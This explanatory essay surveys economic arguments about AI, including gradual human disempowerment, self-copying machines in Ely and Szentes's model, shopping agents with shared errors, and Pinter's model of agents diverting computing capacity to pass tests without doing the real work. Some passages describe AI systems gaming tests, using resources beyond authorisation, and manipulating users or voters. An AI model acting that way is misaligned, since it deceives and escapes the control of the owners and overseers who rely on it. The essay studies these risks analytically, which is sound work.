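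A company can fail at direct alignment, for instance when managers spend the profits on private jets, or at social alignment, when it serves its owners well but harms everyone else. A market has no owner, so only social alignment applies to it. Progress on direct alignment could make social alignment harder. Yudkowsky found it reassuring that companies consist of people who might refuse a terrible order. Replacing those people with machines that did whatever the owner said would remove that protection.

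O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that the economy has to be aligned first, because an economic system that is not aligned with human well-being and a healthy environment can hardly be expected to produce AI that is. They think that competition for profit leads companies to neglect safety, and that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth, possibly in ways that harm humanity. They also expect that if AI made production more efficient, people would mostly produce and consume more, so the environment would benefit little.

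Their remedies come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They would turn the leading AI companies into non-profits with collective ownership, cap the energy that data centres use, and favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own. They would also replace maximising with "satisficing", which means reaching an adequate level of several things without pushing any to an extreme. In the town with 10 units, requiring at least 4 units each of output and clean air would guarantee a value of at least 24. Satisficing also helps if the designers have forgotten something, because a machine that stops when people have enough output has less reason to use up whatever its goal leaves out. But a machine told to make *sure* that people always had enough might keep gathering resources as a precaution.

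The claim that the economy must come first is harder to accept. Developers train their systems to predict text, win people's approval and complete tasks, not to raise GDP, and any of these goals can go wrong in a cooperative as easily as in a corporation. The boat that went round in circles had nothing to do with profit. Economies without a profit motive have also had trouble with proxies. Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made chandeliers too heavy because planners measured output by weight.

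Changing who owns the companies might not stop them from racing either. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and four years later it created a profit-making arm to raise more money. The American and Soviet governments raced to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without any pressure from shareholders. If only one country gave up growth, it would also leave the development of AI to the others.

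O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger case about social alignment. An obedient machine will serve whatever its owner wants, so even a complete technical solution would leave the roaster's neighbours coughing. But a government could deal with much of that problem without giving up growth. O'Neill and colleagues themselves propose taxing companies for the environmental damage they do. This would reduce the smoke even if the economy kept growing, whether the roaster took advice from a machine or a person.

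## Whether markets would still serve people if machines did most of the work

A café owner needs people as workers and as customers. He pays a barista because he cannot make every drink himself, and he tries to please his customers because they have money, most of which they or their families earned by working. If machines could do all of this work for less, employers would need fewer people, and fewer people would have wages to spend in his café. Markets could then stop serving people even if the rules stayed the same. In that case, markets would have tended to be friendly to human interests, but not robustly so.

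### The claim that markets serve people because they need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any machine rebelling or plotting. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
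3. If machines replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, machines may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies spend their profits on changing the law.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps for good.

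The argument depends most on the idea that people influence an economy without trying. Strikes and boycotts are deliberate, but a worker who leaves a job because the hours are bad also steers the economy a little, and so does a shopper who picks the better loaf. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this influence because we have never seen an economy without it.

They support the point with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. The figures show how much the present economy depends on people in general, but they don't show that it serves most of them, since consumer spending would still be 70 per cent of GDP if a thousand families did all of it.

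Firms would replace people largely because their competitors did, in a race like the one among AI developers. Governments tax and regulate human labour but impose few equivalent costs on machines, which makes replacing people more attractive. Students may also stop learning trades they expect machines to take over, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to buy machines.

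Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be as rich as before or richer, but their share of income and their influence over the economy shrink. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

The first can turn into the second. Say that an economy produces 100 units and people receive 80 of them, half of which they spend on food, housing and energy. Years later it produces 1,000 and people receive 160. Their share has fallen from 80 per cent to 16, but their income has doubled. However, if machines compete with them for land and power, food, housing and energy might cost four times as much as before. Even if everything else costs half as much, the things people used to buy for 80 units now cost

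40 × 4 + 40 × ½ = 180

and they can no longer afford them.

Scott Alexander described an earlier form of this worry in 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and each change raises its profits. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, which makes batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody benefits from the growth.

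Alexander also saw why this might not happen. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones have to sell to people or to companies that do. A firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that turns mining robots into steel could supply each other for ever, but nobody has a reason to pay for such a loop. He thought it could arise only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the final customer and each served the next slightly badly. If each layer kept 97 per cent of what the customer wanted and the errors never cancelled out, less than 5 per cent would remain after all hundred layers.

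### Wages and jobs so far

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of income as remarkably stable for over a century, but whether it looks stable depends on the measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that in businesses outside farming it fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to 57 per cent in 2016 and 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fall is weak evidence about AI, because much of it came before anyone could buy access to a language model, and economists had already attributed it to foreign competition, the growth of a few very profitable firms, and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed.

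Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is a more direct test. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controlled for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, but it could not rule out every other cause. For example, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back on junior programmers in particular.

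Other studies found no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots and said they saved time, but their earnings and hours had hardly changed, and the study ruled out average effects of more than about 2 per cent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of occupations in the United States had not shifted unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT.

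These results can all be true. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of a workforce, a 13 per cent fall in their employment lowers the total by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which would be hard to see in national figures. Denmark also differs from the United States, and the Danish records ended in 2024. None of the studies tests the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about machines that can do nearly everything a worker can. But the studies suggest that wages did not collapse as soon as useful systems appeared, so governments may have some time to prepare.

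### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines produce both consumption goods and more machines. Each machine installs a copy of its own software on every machine it makes, and the software determines how many machines it makes before it switches to consumption goods. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so people can always unplug one.

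Suppose there are 1,000 machines, and each lasts a year and produces 3 units of output. Of these, 999 each make one replacement and 2 units of goods. Because of a copying error, the last machine makes an average of 1.1 replacements and 1.9 units of goods. If nobody can tell the machines apart, firms will give them all the same amount of electricity. After 70 years there are still 999 ordinary machines, but the faulty one has about 790 descendants (1.1⁷⁰). The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine now gets less. If 1,000 was the best number of machines to have, people get fewer goods than before. Machines that copy themselves even faster can then displace these, and the process can repeat. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

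Prices can stop the spread of machines that make too many copies of themselves if buyers understand the software perfectly. The price of such a machine can then fall to zero, so a firm that owns one loses money by spending electricity on copies it cannot sell. The faulty line dies out, and the first welfare theorem holds.

One might expect that fairly good inspection would do nearly as well as perfect inspection. Ely and Szentes show that in their model it does not, however accurate the inspection is, because small errors escape it. Say that a faulty machine makes 1 + ε copies. Its advantage over the ordinary kind is ε. An inspector is much less likely to notice a small fault than a large one, so the penalty that prices impose shrinks faster than the advantage does. Take a penalty of 50ε² as an example:

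| Extra copies (ε) | Advantage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Inspection eliminates the machine with the large fault, but the machine with the small fault spreads. Once that machine is common, a slightly faster one can spread in turn.

The result relies on strong assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a response to an earlier draft, suggests dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling every input doubles output. If costs rose as machines multiplied, it would be harder for them to keep reproducing. It also suggests allowing a wider range of contracts between people and machines. A more basic assumption is that each machine copies its own software, errors included. A developer who installed every copy from one tested original would keep errors from building up from one copy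 to the next. That protection would weaken if AI systems wrote each new original themselves.

### Machines that do the shopping

Machines may also do some of the buying. A household might tell an AI agent to keep the kitchen stocked, and no longer check prices itself. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect this to bring markets closer to the textbook ideal in one respect, because agents can compare far more offers than a person would. But nobody can specify everything they want in advance, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing.

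When an agent makes mistakes buying a household's groceries, the household gets groceries that suit it less well, as if it had chosen carelessly. Such mistakes may also stop prices from reflecting what people want, and producers everywhere rely on those prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that the mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer is a small part of a large market and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

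Suppose that 10,000 households each want 10 loaves a month, and that each agent's order is typically off by 2 loaves, too many as often as too few. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by

2 × √10,000 = 200

out of 100,000 loaves, or 0.2 per cent. Bakers will hardly notice, though individual households will still have too much bread or too little. Now suppose that all the households use the same agent, and that it orders 2 loaves too many for everyone. Total orders rise by 20 per cent, the price of bread goes up, and bakers build ovens to supply bread that nobody wanted.

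AI agents seem quite likely to share errors, because a few companies make most of the leading systems and many households would use the same one. A seller who learned how a popular agent chooses could also steer millions of purchases at once. In Hayek's tin example, prices worked well because each manufacturer judged separately what tin was worth to him. If one system makes that judgement for everybody, the price contains much less information than if the same number of buyers had judged separately.

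### An agent with a task of its own

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a November 2026 paper by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that each hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing what the tests are meant to measure. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, which is an incomplete proxy for what the owner wants. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent divides the capacity.

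The agent diverts capacity until a little more useful work would be worth as much to it as a little more diversion:

m × (extra profit from useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here b is the capacity the agent diverts to the unauthorised task, and ψ is the weight it puts on that task. Each further unit of diverted capacity is worth less to the agent than the last, at a rate that depends on the constant b₀. m is the share of profit owners can expect to keep, given possible disasters.

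Market prices restrain the agents. Imagine that the agents at many software firms spend more of their capacity on passing tests. The firms now have less useful computing for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers, and wages fall. Useful computing has become scarcer and the engineers who work with it have become cheaper, so each remaining unit adds more to profit. An agent that cares about profit at all then has more reason to return to its job. The owner does nothing to bring this about. (An agent that cared only about its score would not respond.)

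Shared risk weakens this restraint. In Pinter's model, diversion anywhere raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, as might happen if agents broke into systems that many firms use. As that chance rises, m falls, and useful work is worth less to the agent. Its score on the unauthorised task does not fall, because a coding agent gets credit for passing a test even if the firm later loses its income. So diversion by some agents gives the others a reason to divert more.

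One of Pinter's numerical examples shows how this can produce two very different outcomes. In the table, which applies his formulas to that example, all agents divert the same share of their capacity:

| Share diverted | Chance of disaster | Value to the agent of a little more useful work | Value to the agent of a little more diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 15% | 53% | 0.109 | 0.092 |
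| 35% | 83% | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.024 | 0.024 |

If agents divert 15 per cent of computing, useful work is worth more to them than diversion, so they cut back to 3 per cent. At 60 per cent, diversion is worth more, so they increase it to 87 per cent. They stop there because useful computing has become so scarce that it is worth supplying even with a small chance of keeping the profit. The two uses are also worth the same at 35 per cent, but this is a tipping point, and a small change in what agents expect would move them towards 3 or 87 per cent. The same economy, with the same machines, can therefore settle in a good state or a bad one. Even the good state is alarming in this example, which assumes that a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output.

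To find more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models for estimates and collected twelve sets of answers. The central estimates imply a single outcome, in which agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Some of the more pessimistic answers implied a chance of disaster above 60 per cent. Pinter presents this work as exploratory and notes that the low level of diversion comes mostly from the models' assumptions. The estimates are also guesses, rather than measurements of how often AI agents misuse computing power.

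In another of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks and the labour share falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Output rises by about 5 per cent and agents divert less, because useful work has become more rewarding, but wages fall by about 11 per cent. Pinter assumes that all wages and profits go to people, so his model does not cover what would happen if they stopped receiving either.

### People may keep their wages, their shares or their votes

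People would become as powerless as Kulveit and colleagues fear only if they lost their wages, had no other secure claim on what machines produce, and could not change the rules. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people would not lose their wages. He reasons that even if machines are better at everything, their number will be limited, so it pays to use them where their lead is greatest. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or give 10 haircuts, while a barber can write 1 report or give 5 haircuts. If an hour of machine time costs 20 dollars, a machine's haircut costs 2 dollars. The barber can charge the same and earn 10 dollars an hour, while the machine is better used for writing reports.

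Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI replied in 2025, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain from trade, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Suppose machines become so plentiful that an hour of their work costs 2 dollars. A haircut then costs 20 cents, and the barber's pay falls to 1 dollar an hour. An hour's pay still buys him as many reports or haircuts as before, because they have become cheaper too, but only a tenth as much of anything whose price has not fallen, such as land and perhaps the food grown on it. Smith's argument therefore holds as long as machines are scarce or people will pay extra for a human barber. Governments could also reserve some land and energy for human use.

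Others accept that wages may disappear but expect people to live on what they own. Alexander called humans the "stockholders of last resort", since somebody must have invested in the first company, even if many automated funds now separate that investor from the factory. Law could preserve this link. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations" that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. They mainly want to make somebody accountable when an AI system does harm, but the rule would also direct the profits to human owners.

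This reply has two weaknesses. First, most people own very little capital. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so the owners could prosper while nearly everyone else lost their income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel predict extreme inequality for this reason if machines can fully replace workers, and they favour heavy taxes on capital. Second, people can own a company without controlling it. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect the surviving algorithmic corporations to pursue goals that mostly match those of their AI managers. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own all the firms and electricity but still end up with nothing, because the machines stop making anything for them and the price of electricity falls to zero.

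A third group of critics would rely on the state to redistribute income, and the tax needed looks manageable. If output grew from 100 to 1,000 while wages fell from 60 to nothing, a tax of 6 per cent of output would replace all the lost wages. It is less clear why a government would keep collecting and sharing the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states educated their citizens and gave them the vote partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxing machines' output would need its citizens much less.

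Countries that live on oil offer some evidence. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund for its citizens, whereas the rulers of Equatorial Guinea have grown rich while many of their people remain poor. Norway was a long-established democracy before it found oil, which suggests that people who already have power can keep it for some time after the state stops needing their taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army, police and offices, and a state with capable enough machines might not.

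*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists further conditions for redistributing wealth and then letting people trade to work in such an economy. Officials would need to be able to check what much more capable systems were doing. The law would need a settled rule on whose welfare counts, including whether any machine's does. Nobody could be free to reshape what other people want. For example, if a company's machines persuaded voters that they didn't want a grant, the voters might approve of the result, and a government that judged policies by voters' preferences would see no harm. Perrier also points out that money cannot make up for the loss of some rights, so a generous grant might still leave people worse off if they had no say.

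*The Selfish Machine* disputes Dan Hendrycks's warning that natural selection through competition would make AI systems selfish. It argues that people choose which systems to copy, and can look ahead and choose docile ones, as farmers did with cattle. Even a ruthless market need not reward selfishness if customers do not want it. But *The Selfish Machine* concedes that superintelligent systems could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. Choosing docile systems is a good answer to Ely and Szentes as long as people can tell which systems are docile. It is less of an answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, since a perfectly docile machine can still take a barber's customers.

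### Paying suppliers for how much they help

Most of these replies are about making sure people still have money. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with the information markets get from how people spend it. For example, a social media user wants meaningful connection, but the program that chooses what he sees measures only how long he looks, the company counts daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. None of these measures captures what he wanted, so more capable machines at any of these levels would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

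One proposed remedy is to use AI intermediaries that promote what people find meaningful. Such an intermediary could buy services for a large group of users and pay suppliers according to how much the users benefited, instead of by the sale or the minute.

Say a lonely man can use one of two apps. The first shows him videos for an hour a day, and the second finds him a walking group and takes up five minutes a day. If advertisers pay 2 cents a minute, the first app earns $216 from him over 180 days and the second earns $18. Investors will fund the first. Now suppose an intermediary asks its members to rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 when they join and again after six months, and pays the app's supplier $250 for each point of improvement. If the walking group takes him from 8 to 6, the second app earns $500, and investors have a reason to fund it.

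However, a supplier can earn that money without helping anybody. People often sign up for help at a bad moment and would have felt better anyway. If similar people on a waiting list go from 8 to 7 in the same six months, the intermediary should credit the app with only one of the two points. It can correct for this by choosing at random who waits and paying only for the difference between the groups. The payment then falls to 250 dollars, which is still slightly more than the advertisers would pay the other app.

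A random waiting list chosen by the intermediary also makes it harder for suppliers to pick the easiest customers, a serious problem where they can choose whom to serve. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, whose health got worse as a result. An app paid according to how much its users improve would also benefit from turning away people it expected to remain lonely.

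The hardest kind of gaming to prevent is a supplier influencing the answers people give. An app might give the man an artificial companion that listens to him every evening. He reports a loneliness of 3, and he stops seeing his sister. He may be better off on the preference account, since he chose the companion and likes it, but on the well-being account he may have lost something the question did not cover. A waiting list would not reveal the problem, because the app did cause the change in his answer. The intermediary could ask more questions, or ask the sister, but a supplier with capable machines would learn to influence those answers too.

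Edelman and colleagues hope to reduce the problem by representing people's values in more detail, so that a system could tell a lasting value from a passing urge or an addiction. They describe this general approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It would help most when a supplier exploits a habit that the user regrets. If the supplier has changed what the user values, the approach would help less, because the system would have to decide whether the user had learned something or been manipulated.

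Someone also has to check the intermediary. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. An intermediary that took money from suppliers would face the same temptation, so its members should pay it, and a separate organisation should measure the results. Many intermediaries with different measures might also be better than one. A single very large intermediary could bargain harder with suppliers, but a flaw in its measure would affect all its members, and their errors would no longer be independent in the way Hadfield and Koh require.

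The idea seems worth trying first in areas where independent people can verify the benefit cheaply and users would notice if it weren't real, such as teaching someone to read. It would make people's spending better reflect what they need, but it would not give them more money to spend. People who had lost their wages could take part only if they had assets or if a government paid for them, as many governments now do for health care.
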